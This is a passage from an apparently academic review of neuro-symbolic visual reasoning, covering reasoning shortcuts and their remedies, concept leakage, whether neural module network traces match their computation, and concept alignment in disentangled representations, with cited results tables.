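The numbers grow quickly. In Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, the example is a system that receives three bits and has to say whether the number of ones is odd. Four combinations of bits lead to each answer, and the network may report any of the four for any other. In general, if |*S*ᵧ| combinations lead to answer *y*, the number of mappings that fit is ∏ |*S*ᵧ|^|*S*ᵧ|, with the product taken over all answers. Restrictions on the network reduce it:

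| Restriction | Mappings that give every correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| Different combinations must get different descriptions | 4! × 4! = 576 |
| Each reported bit depends only on the matching true bit | 4 |
| One shared network reads every bit | 1 |

Marconato, Teso and Passerini give the first two counts, and the others follow from the same reasoning. If each reported bit depends only on its own true bit, the network must flip an even number of the three bits to answer correctly, which leaves four options. A shared network flips all three or none, and flipping all three would change the answer. With only two bits, a shared network could flip both and still answer correctly every time.

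### When disentanglement helps

The last two rows of the table list forms of disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues tested how much these help three neural-symbolic systems in practice, on the three-bit task and on adding two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all concepts that lead to an answer, as in the formula above. Semantic Loss penalises a network for concepts and answers that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each system and task, they trained models until 30 were nearly optimal.

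All of these models learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, and 83–100% did on addition, depending on the system. None learned one when the network had to read each bit or digit separately.

This is the best evidence for disentanglement, but it depends on the task. Reading the digits separately works for addition because it stops the network from swapping them, and the sums then fix each digit's value. In CLE4EVR, two objects match exactly when they have the same colour and shape, so a network that describes the two attributes together could rename the hundred colour-shape pairs in any of 100! ways (roughly 9 × 10¹⁵⁷) without changing its answers. Separating the attributes removes nearly all of these shortcuts but leaves the 13 trillion in which colours are renamed only as colours and shapes only as shapes.

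Gaps in the data can also defeat disentanglement. In a second experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half of them with two even digits and half with two odd ones. All the networks read the digits separately. Their answers earned F1 scores of 85 for DeepProbLog, 99 for Semantic Loss and 98 for Logic Tensor Networks. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) The scores for the digits themselves were close to zero:

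| F1 score for the digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy term encourages a network to use all ten digits about equally often. No single remedy worked for any of the systems, and Semantic Loss still learned poor concepts even with the best combination. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this is because Semantic Loss computes its answers with an extra neural layer, which gives it more freedom.

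### Reconstruction, extra tasks and labels

Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts. This prevents it from giving different things the same description, because the decoder would lack the information to draw the right one, but it does not prevent renaming. If the network labels every red object "green", the decoder can learn to paint "green" objects red. All 13 trillion CLE4EVR vocabularies would pass this test. Redrawing a real street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

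Multitask training is more promising for question answering, because different types of question about the same scenes are in effect different tasks, and a mapping has to satisfy the rules of all of them. Adding "What colour is it?" to the CLE4EVR task would cut the 13 trillion vocabularies to 3.6 million, and also adding "What shape is it?" would leave only the correct one.

Marconato and colleagues tested the idea on digits. When the systems learned only to add a few pairs, their concept scores were zero, but the scores rose to 98–100 when they learned both the sum and the product of each pair. Adding the product helps because the two results together determine which digits are in the pair, and other pairs can determine their order. For example, two digits with sum 9 and product 20 must be the solutions of *t*² − 9*t* + 20 = 0, which are 4 and 5. The 2026 overview lists successful tests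 of this remedy only for arithmetic tasks, so the argument about CLEVR-style questions rests on the mathematics rather than on an experiment.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but ruling out every shortcut can take many labels. In the three-bit task, labelling three of the four combinations for each answer still leaves 4 × 4 = 16 mappings. Adding perfect reconstruction leaves only the correct mapping, but six of the eight combinations still need labels, and the number of combinations doubles with every added bit.

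On real images, concept labels also lowered the score on the final task. BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as "red light", and four possible actions. Trained on the actions alone, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5, but its action score fell to 68.2. Some of the labels were wrong, especially those needed for left turns, which limits how well any system trained on them could do.

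In a less laborious version, people label a few typical examples of each concept, and the system classifies new objects by their similarity to these. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this prevented shortcuts on digits, simple geometric figures and CLEVR-like scenes, but not on BDD-OIA. It works only if objects with the same property form a recognisable group in the network's internal representation.

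### How good are the concepts in practice?

Bortolotti and colleagues measured concept quality on three rsbench tasks. The first is the addition task with only even or only odd pairs. The second, Kand-Logic, asks whether two images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, and the third uses computer-generated traffic scenes. Besides DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, they tested a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and computes the answer from them with a simple learned layer. They also tested an ordinary neural network and one that starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Each cell gives the F1 score for the answers, then for the concepts:

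| | Even/odd addition | Kand-Logic | Traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 |
| CLIP-based network | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 |

The concept bottleneck model has the best concepts partly because it was the only one trained with some concept labels. The last two networks have no named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate them from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise. The comparison between the first two rows and the rest is therefore rough. But DeepProbLog, the kind of system that people call interpretable, has a large gap between its answers and its own concepts on all three tasks.

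They also tested the traffic systems with the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62 and the ordinary network's from 93 to 47. The CLIP-based network lost nine points, the smallest drop, despite its low concept score. Bad concepts can cause failures under new rules, but in this experiment the concept score was a poor predictor of which system would fail most.

One rsbench measure, concept collapse, tests whether a network uses fewer concept values than it should. In the addition task, DeepProbLog used only about half of the digits. Collapse is harder to repair than consistent mislabeling. A person can correct the name afterwards if a system always calls red "green", but renaming won't separate red from blue if the system calls both "green".

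### Proving that there are no shortcuts

For some tasks, one can prove in advance that correct answers guarantee correct concepts. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues give a theorem that if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts. The theorem also requires that splitting probability between two sets of concepts with different answers never makes the system more certain of an answer, and DeepProbLog's probability rules meet this condition. Because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, we can conclude little from it about a network that is right 95% of the time.

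Some systems also learn their rules, as OCCAM did when it replaced the program with a neural network. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) defines success more loosely for these systems. The learned concepts may have a different order or different names as long as the learned rules undo the change. A system that calls red "green" is acceptable if its rules match, because a person only has to correct the labels.

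But learned rules also allow new kinds of shortcut. In one example, a system has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, and it is trained only on even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs. The system could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Here both the concepts and the rule are wrong, and correcting the labels would not help. Bortolotti and colleagues found that the usual remedies often failed in this setting.

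Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for shortcuts by checking whether the rules allow more than one way to match a list of names to the network's groups of similar objects. If the rules still hold after two names are swapped, there is a shortcut, but there can also be one when every such swap breaks the rules. Suppose the names are 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each group's number to be one more than the previous group's, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names in 0, 1, 2 breaks the rules, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy them just as 0, 1, 2 does.

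Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For smaller tasks, their program searches all possible matches and, if it finds a shortcut, adds constraints that fix individual names until only the intended match is left.

They also work out how many labels are needed to choose among the matches that fit. With *r* names and *k* + 1 possible matches, at least log_r(*k* + 1) labels, rounded up, are needed, and labelling every disputed group is always enough. For the colours in CLE4EVR, these bounds are 7 and 10. The actual number is 9, because each label fixes one colour and the tenth follows by elimination. Nine well-chosen objects, each labelled with its colour and shape, would therefore identify the correct vocabulary among 13 trillion, provided that the network already separates the colours and shapes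 correctly. This is the strongest practical argument for disentanglement here. Disentanglement does not supply the names, but it can mean that very few labels are needed to add them.

### Showing which concepts are in doubt

A system could also keep its shortcuts but show which concepts they affect. A method called bears, described in the 2026 overview, trains five to ten perception networks and encourages them to find different solutions. In CLE4EVR, each network would probably have a different name for red, so the average of their predictions would be very uncertain. The networks would agree in a task that fixes the colour names.

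A single network usually cannot express doubt between two readings of an image if it gives each concept an independent probability. Suppose a system has to say whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different, and the image shows a 1 and a 0. The correct answer, "different", fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network could give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, but because the probabilities are independent, (1, 1) and (0, 0) would then also get a 25% chance each, and both lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading, even though it has no evidence for it. A probability of 0.99 for "red" in a trace may reflect this pressure rather than good evidence about the colour.

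### When a correct symbol carries too much

A correctly named concept can also be misleading if its value carries information beyond what the name says, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a system gives "cube" a probability of 0.90 for red cubes and 0.97 for blue ones. Both values round to yes, which is correct, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect a problem. But a later network could learn that a cube value below 0.93 means red, and answer questions about colour from a column labelled "shape".

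Leakage can occur only if a system's values have room for extra information and a later step can use it. NS-VQA's table has little room because it stores one definite word per attribute. OCCAM's graded concepts for GQA had much more room, and a neural network used them to compute the answer. NS-CL is in between. Its soft execution runs programs on probabilities using fixed arithmetic. This arithmetic cannot decode an arbitrary signal, but small probabilities can still add up and distort a count.

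Mutual information gives a natural way to measure leakage. Some information about colour in a shape value is legitimate, because the two may be correlated in the images, so the measure has to subtract it:

leakage = *I*(reported shape; colour) − *I*(true shape; colour)

Suppose half the objects are cubes and half are spheres, and every object is red or blue. Three quarters of the cubes and one quarter of the spheres are red. The true shape then reveals 0.19 bits about the colour. If the decimals in the reported value reveal the colour exactly, they carry 1 bit about it, so the leakage is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 bits. With "answer" in place of "colour", the formula measures how much more the reported concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does.

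A simpler test is to replace the reported values with the true ones and run the last step again. If the concepts alone produced the answers, accuracy should stay the same or improve. If accuracy falls, the last step was using other information in the values. Someone correcting the system could then change its answer about a cube's colour just by raising the object's "cube" score from 0.90 to 1.

However, leakage can sometimes help. The theorems about shortcuts assume that the listed concepts are enough to determine the answer, but in practice a list may be incomplete. Suppose a table has columns for colour and shape but not material, and the question is whether an object is metal. If half the objects of every colour and shape are metal, a system that uses only those two properties can only guess. If its shape values also carry some information about shininess, it can answer correctly. Removing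 this leakage would make the shape values represent only shape, but the answers would be less accurate.

If "cube" still applies to all cubes and nothing else, the table still describes the scene correctly. But it is misleading as an explanation of the answer, because it doesn't show that the material played a part.

A cleaner solution is to put the missing information in extra, unnamed columns. CBM-AUC, one of the models Marconato and colleagues include for comparison on BDD-OIA, learns unnamed concepts alongside the 21 named ones. It scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, compared with 68.2 and 60.5 for DeepProbLog with concept labels. The two models differ in other ways, so the extra columns may not be the reason. But the result suggests that a system can use information outside its vocabulary without making the named concepts worse. A person would at least see that part of the answer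 came from unnamed columns.

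## Do the displayed reasoning steps match what the system computes?

The displayed steps match the computation when ordinary code carries them out, as in NS-VQA, but often do not when each step is a small neural network. Designers name each network after a task, such as "find" or "count", but usually train it only to help produce correct answers. The network may therefore not perform the task it is named after, a problem similar to a reasoning shortcut, in which a learned concept does not match its name.

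### Programs made of small networks

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced networks that a program assembles for each question from small reusable parts called modules. IEP, TbD and Prob-NMN belong to this family. In most versions, the modules pass one another attention maps, which are grids with one number for each patch of the image. A high number marks a patch that matters for the next step.

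Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, used these modules, among others:

| Module | Input | Output | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | words, image | map | multiplies each patch's features by a vector made from the words, then reduces the result to one number |
| `relocate` | map, words, image | map | does the same, but also multiplies by a summary of the patches in the input map |
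| `and`, `or` | two maps | map | takes the smaller or larger value at each patch |
| `count`, `exist` | map | answer | adds up the map's values, with learned weights for each possible answer |
| `describe` | map, words, image | answer | summarises the patches in the map and scores each possible answer |

For "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", a suitable program would be

describe[colour](and(find[cube], relocate[left](find[blue sphere])))

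If the modules work as their names suggest, `find[blue sphere]` highlights the sphere and `relocate[left]` turns this into a map of everything to its left. The `and` module keeps only the area that `find[cube]` also highlights, and `describe` reads the colour from that area. A person can look at each map, so the design seems to offer a readable trace without a scene table.

### Why "find" need not find anything

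Only the `and` and `or` modules are fixed, and the others learn what to do from the final answers. Andreas and colleagues call their modules' labels "a notational convenience", because nobody programs the cat module to recognise cats. They expected it to specialise in cats anyway, since the same module has to work in many different questions. Hu and colleagues describe a module as "merely a function with parameters" and do not restrict what it learns.

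Suppose someone asks "How many blue things are large?" about the example scene, which contains a small blue cylinder and a large blue sphere. At least two sets of intermediate results lead to the right answer:

| Step | As the names suggest | Also correct |
|---|---|---|
| `find[blue]` | cylinder, sphere | sphere |
| `filter[large]` | sphere | sphere |
| `count` | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, `find` performs both steps and `filter` does nothing. Training that checks only the answer cannot distinguish the two columns.

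`find` can take over the second step only if its input shows that the question mentions size. The original design made this difficult by giving each word its own module. In Hu and colleagues' later design, `find` selects which words of the question to use, and in one CLEVR example it picked up "right" as well as "metallic red thing". They suggest that it focused on the left half of the image because a later step would look to the right of whatever it found. This may be a sensible strategy, but a reader would expect the module to search the whole image.

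An answer can also bypass the modules. Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' prediction with one from a network that received only the question. On the first VQA dataset, the modules alone scored 42.7%, a question-only network scored 48.8%, and the combination scored 54.8%. The attention maps therefore leave out a large part of how the combined system reached its answers.

### Maps that a person can read

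*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) made IEP more accurate by letting its modules pass 128 numbers per patch instead of one. Nobody can read these numbers as a map, so the researchers used gradients to show which parts of the image most affected the answer. Swapping one module for another, such as "left" for "right", changed both the highlighted objects and the answer. They concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions", but their evidence was a set of selected pictures.

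Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) found in *Transparency by Design* that such pictures were unreliable for intermediate steps. When they changed the last step of a program from identifying a colour to identifying a size, the picture for an earlier module also changed, although that module's computation stayed the same.

Their system, TbD, returns to attention maps with one number between 0 and 1 per patch. Each module that selects objects multiplies the image features by the map it receives, so it cannot simply ignore the previous step. Mascharka and colleagues claim that modules built this way produce readable attention maps without losing accuracy.

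They tested the claim on 10,000 CLEVR-style questions about 1,000 images for which they knew the outline of every object. For each module that looks for a property, they checked whether the centre of each highlighted region fell on a correct object. Precision is the share of highlighted regions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the module highlighted:

| | Accuracy on CLEVR | Precision | Recall |
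|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With a penalty on attention | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With the penalty and finer maps | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first version's low precision came mostly from faint attention on the empty background, which later modules had learned to ignore. A small penalty on all attention removed this background attention. Precision more than doubled while answer accuracy fell slightly, so accuracy had been a very poor guide to how readable the attention maps were.

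The maps also helped find a fault. On CLEVR-CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders swap colours between the two splits, a TbD trained on split A recognised 90% of shapes in familiar colours but 22% in the swapped ones. It recognised colours almost equally well in both cases. The map for "cube" missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, while the map for "brown" was correct.

This is good evidence that modules can learn their intended roles under favourable conditions. CLEVR's objects are easy to recognise, and Mascharka and colleagues trained the modules with the correct program for every question. The maps also stop before the end of the computation, because the modules that identify a property, count objects or compare two results output many numbers per patch, as IEP's modules do. For "How many cubes are left of the blue sphere?", a person can check that the last map highlights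 the correct cube, but cannot see how the system gets from that map to the answer "1".

### Checking the modules on photographs

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) wrote that researchers called module networks interpretable without testing this in practice, and they ran a study with human users. Neither that study nor the coherence tests for Prob-NMN, which compare whole programs with one another, checked individual modules. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked them directly by comparing each module's output with what a person would expect from its name.

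For images they used NLVR2, in which a system sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. "All the dogs are black" becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The network builds on LXMERT, an early vision-language model. A detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. In one example with a dog that was not black, the basic network correctly answered "false" even though its `find` module had missed one of the dogs.

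Experts drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples. A module selects a box if it assigns the box a probability above 0.5, and the selection counts as correct if the area the box shares with an expert's box is more than half the area the two cover together. The faithfulness score is the F1 score for these selections, averaged over the examples. All the networks received correct programs, so mistakes in translating the sentence could not lower the score. Even perfect modules would have scored only 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a suitable box.

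| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, extra supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The basic network, which used the flexible counter, was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules rarely did what their names suggest. Its `count` module is a neural network that receives each box's features as well as its probability, so it can recognise objects itself. In one case it correctly counted three objects although `find` had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities.

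Subramanian and colleagues made three changes. First, they removed the features from the counter's input. Simply summing the probabilities forces `find` to make them useful, but it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it and, as in NS-CL, lets small probabilities add up to whole objects. The restricted counter also works without the features, but it has a few hundred learned weights that it can use to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes.

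Another change was to encode each module's words without the rest of the sentence. LXMERT normally represents each word in the context of the whole sentence, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may already contain "red", and `find[car]` may return only the red cars. In one example, the original `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating. After the change, it selected them correctly.

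Finally, they trained `find` and `filter` on GQA questions for which they knew the correct boxes. They then trained the network on NLVR2, still using only the final answers.

Together the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The size of the gain depends on how the scores are averaged. Faithfulness rises from 0.11 to 0.38 when all the examples are pooled, and from 0.39 to 0.55 when the average is taken over every use of a module. The improvement is clear in each case, but even the best network scores well below the ceiling.

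Part of the remaining gap may be due to poor recognition. The best network's `find` scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 on safety pins. The score doesn't distinguish a module that looks for safety pins and misses them from one that looks for something else. NS-VQA would also lose points for an error in its scene table, even though its trace shows exactly what the executor did. The score is stricter than faithfulness as defined in earlier sections because it also requires the intermediate results to be correct.

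### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on DROP, a collection of questions about written passages, many of them reports of football games. Here each module spreads a probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and annotators marked the phrases it should select in 215 questions. If *p*ⱼ is the probability on word *j*, the score for a module is

−Σ (over correct phrases) log Σ (over words *j* in the phrase) *p*ⱼ

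Lower scores are better. If one phrase is correct, a module that gives it half the probability scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6. With two correct phrases, the best possible score is 1.39, because the module has to divide its probability between them.

| Network | F1 score for answers | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No annotated programs, with a direct-answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
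| No annotated programs, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Annotated programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Annotated programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Annotated programs and supervised modules | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Training on 4,000 annotated programs was not enough to make the modules faithful. Faithfulness improved most when Subramanian and colleagues also gave some automatically generated labels to the modules that find numbers and dates, and in this case accuracy did not fall.

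The direct-answer module takes an answer from the passage without any visible steps. Removing it made the rest of the network more faithful but lowered the score by 2.7 points, probably because some questions need operations that the other modules lack.

Subramanian and colleagues also argue that a network needs a module for each elementary step. If no module picks the largest number, `find[touchdown]` has to pick out the longest touchdown itself. The network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, which is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2. This result supports the argument only if that network also had the extra labels.

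### Does faithfulness help with new questions?

The evidence is mixed on whether a network copes better with new combinations of modules when each module does its own job. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues tested three kinds of unfamiliar program, such as programs longer than any in training. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined vision-language models whose reasoning steps combine text with visual evidence, and likewise found no consistent relation between accuracy and the faithfulness of the visual part.

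On DROP, however, supervising the modules raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. The networks were trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Supervision probably helped because a `find` module that has learned to return only the longest touchdown can't be used to find the shortest, whereas one that returns all the touchdowns works for both.

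Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, observed this behaviour in an ordinary module network for DROP. Its `find[field goal]` step directly selected the longest or shortest field goal, depending on the question. The step had the same name each time, but its input words carried different context, so the module could behave differently. This weakens the hope that reusing a module in many questions will give it a fixed meaning.

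Their remedy needs no labels for the module's output. If two questions about the same passage share a step, training penalises the difference between the two results of that step:

KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₂) + KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*₁)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which VAEs also use, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the module's outputs for the two questions. If the same output has to work for questions about the longest field goal, the shortest and the total number, it must include all the field goals. Gupta and colleagues report that the penalty improved the intermediate results and the answers, including answers to unfamiliar kinds of question.

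### Wrong programs and right answers

These tests mostly assume a correct program, but a system that writes its own program can get it wrong. Yi and colleagues found that IEP recovered the annotated programs for about half of CLEVR questions after training on 9,000 annotated programs. NS-VQA recovered 88% after training on 500, and nearly all after 9,000.

Johnson and colleagues report that IEP answered 88.6% of the questions correctly with 9,000 annotated programs. If the two results come from comparable runs, IEP answered more than a third of the questions correctly with a program that did not match. Yi and colleagues write that IEP tends to "fake" long, wrong programs that lead to the right answer, but they give a few examples rather than a count. Some mismatches are harmless. Filtering for blue things and then for spheres gives the same result as filtering in the reverse order, but an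 exact comparison would mark one of the two programs as wrong.

IEP's training makes such programs likely. After a first stage on annotated programs, its modules are trained to produce the right answers from whatever programs the generator outputs, including wrong ones. If the generator regularly leaves out a step, another module can learn to make up for it. NS-VQA's operations cannot adapt in this way, so a wrong program usually gives a wrong answer and receives no reward. Training therefore pushes the question parser more strongly toward the right program.

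NS-VQA also has this problem. With only 270 annotated programs, it answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. If it did equally well with 500, about one program in eight did not match the reference program even though the answer was right. But a person can still tell what such a program does by reading it, because `filter_color[blue]` always selects the objects listed as blue. In IEP, `filter_color[blue]` only names a network, which may have learned to do something else.

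Correct answers remain weak evidence of correct programs in newer systems. *GeoScope* (2026) applies generated programs to very large aerial and satellite images, and compares 60 counting programs with the questions they were meant to answer. Only 27 expressed every condition in the question. The system answered 41% of questions correctly when the program was acceptable and 42% when it was faulty.

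### Steps that are faithful by construction

Supporters of symbolic execution reply that a system can avoid misnamed steps. In NS-VQA, fixed code computes the answer using only the scene table and the program, so each operation does exactly what it is defined to do. Anyone can repeat the calculation by hand, or change an entry in the table and predict the new answer, unless the program fails and NS-VQA returns a guess.

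*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls this kind of trace "faithful by construction", though it is about business processes rather than images. It contrasts these traces with explanations written by language models, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) gives a visual example in which a model attends to the right part of the image but its text describes the wrong attribute.

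The guarantee depends on which parts of the reasoning are learned:

| System | What passes between steps | What determines each step |
|---|---|---|
| IEP | 128 numbers per patch | training |
| TbD | one number per patch, except in the last steps | training, except for `and` and `or` |
| NS-CL | one probability per object for most steps | fixed arithmetic on learned concepts |
| NS-VQA | objects and values from the table | fixed code |

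Methods that use rules only during training, such as Semantic Loss, do not guarantee that the displayed reasoning steps match what the system computes. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, that the reasoning can be inspected only if the symbolic part remains explicit when the system answers.

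Marra and colleagues also note that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. For example, when NS-VQA listed a red cube as a cylinder, its trace did not show that the colour caused the error. They suggest studying the network separately, for instance by identifying the circuits that compute a symbol.

A trace can be faithful by construction and still explain nothing. Suppose a neural network receives the image and the question and writes a table with a single column called "answer", which a one-step program then reads. The trace shows only that step, although all the reasoning took place in the network. NS-VQA's trace is much more informative because its scene parser never receives the question and so cannot work out the answer in advance. The more the question influences a system's symbols, as it does in Eiter and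 colleagues' solver and the adjusted version of ∇-FOL, the more of the reasoning the trace can leave out.

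## Can people understand what a disentangled representation shows them?

People can often understand a disentangled representation if each part varies in a simple way with a property they already have a word for. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee that the property will have a name or that the relationship will be simple. The evidence from human participants is also limited. Some experiments test people on disentangled codes and others on question-answering systems with visible steps, but few test the two together.

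### Separation by intervention

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define disentanglement by interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value rather than relying on the values in the data. Interventions can separate the effects of correlated factors. In the example scene, the large objects are also the metal ones, so a number that stores size will differ between metal and rubber objects. Re-rendering the cube in rubber at the same size leaves the number unchanged, which shows that it does not depend on material.

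Let *m* be a number in the code, *g* the value of one factor, and *h* the values of all the others. The definition compares how *m* behaves when someone sets only *g* with how it behaves when they set everything:

*d*(*p*(*m* | do(*g*)), *p*(*m* | do(*g*, *h*)))

Here *d* measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are the same. The score for *m* and the factor is the largest difference that any choice of *h* can produce, averaged over the values of *g*. If the score is 0, no change to the rest of the scene affects *m* once the factor is fixed. A code is disentangled if every number in it has at least one factor for which the score is 0.

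This definition does not restrict how *m* depends on its factor. Even a number that is always 7 passes the test.

### The naming game

Marconato and colleagues link interpretability to a game in which a person tries to name a machine's variables. The person has a knob for each factor of the scene and a display of the machine's numbers. If they turn the size knob to enlarge a cube and only the third number changes, rising steadily, they can call that number "size".

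With the evenly mixed code from earlier, *a* = *s* + *r* and *b* = *s* − *r*, the game fails because turning either the size knob or the redness knob changes both numbers. Disentanglement prevents this kind of failure, but the game can also fail with a perfectly disentangled code.

Suppose a number depends only on an object's hue, measured in degrees around the colour wheel. We cut the wheel into 360 slices and number them either in order or at random:

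| Hue | Ordered code | Shuffled code |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (red) | 0 | 212 |
| 1° (red) | 1 | 35 |
| 2° (red) | 2 | 340 |
| 120° (green) | 120 | 213 |
| 240° (blue) | 240 | 36 |

Both codes score 0 on the test above because changing the object's shape or size never affects them. Both also identify the slice exactly, so each carries log₂ 360, or about 8.5, bits of information if all hues are equally common. A program could run `filter_color[red]` on either code if it had a list of the numbers that count as red.

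A person who turns the hue knob will see that only this number changes, so they may well call it "hue". But they will not be able to read its values without a key with 360 entries. In the shuffled code, 212 is red and 213 is green, and knowing the number for one shade of red does not help to predict the number for the next. Shuffling is a much smaller problem for a list of eight named colours, because the key needs only eight entries.

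Marconato and colleagues present this kind of shuffling as an extreme case. A VAE is unlikely to learn it, because the noise in its code would keep turning red objects green. A milder and more plausible failure is that the number rises and then falls as the factor increases, so two values of the factor get the same number.

### What concept alignment adds

Concept alignment requires a code to be disentangled and simple enough for the naming game to work. For a factor with a natural order, such as size, the average value of *m* must always rise or always fall as the factor increases. This rules out the shuffled hue code but allows a size number that runs from large to small, since a person can find the direction by changing the number once. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model's two concepts work consistently but have each other's names, so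 swapping the labels fixes the problem.

Alignment also allows several copies of the same factor. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, one number gives the temperature of a piece of metal in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit. A person can trace both back to temperature, so a code can be aligned without being compact.

Some factors, such as shape, have no natural order. Others, such as an angle θ, can be sensibly represented by the pair (sin θ, cos θ), even though neither number always rises with θ. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues let a block of numbers represent one factor or several related ones, as long as the person can anticipate how the block will change. What a person can anticipate depends on their knowledge and mental capacity, and the researchers suggest measuring it in user studies.

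Matching a code to concepts takes far fewer labelled examples when the code is aligned. If a code mixes ℓ yes/no concepts, working out how it relates to them may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples. With an aligned code, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once is enough to find its match. For ten concepts, that is roughly ten examples instead of up to 1,024.

Alignment also rules out concept leakage, but it does not make an explanation faithful.

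### Whose concepts?

The factors that generate an image may differ from the concepts people use to describe it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple. Biological processes make it look ripe, but most people know little about these processes and notice only that the apple is red. Whitney makes a similar point about share prices. The best single factor for predicting them might combine public opinion, consumer confidence and expectations about interest rates, but people would find three separate numbers easier to understand.

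Alignment therefore depends on the person. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to the patient. Someone who cannot tell red from green could read the word "red" in a scene table but could not check it against the image. Labels collected from other people may not match the concepts of the person who later uses the system, even when they use the same words.

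The match can be imperfect. People communicate well enough while disagreeing slightly about what words mean, and only the concepts that appear in the explanations need to match. Even with a perfect match, a person may fail to understand an explanation because they are inattentive or have too much to read.

A more basic objection is that a machine may use concepts that people have no words for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will have to invent new words for them. *Concept frustration* (2026) adds that an unnamed concept can distort the relations between named ones, and that naming it can remove the resulting contradictions. If so, matching a system to the words its user already knows may leave out part of what the system has learned. CLEVR largely avoids this problem because its designers chose factors with familiar names.

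### An interpretability score without people

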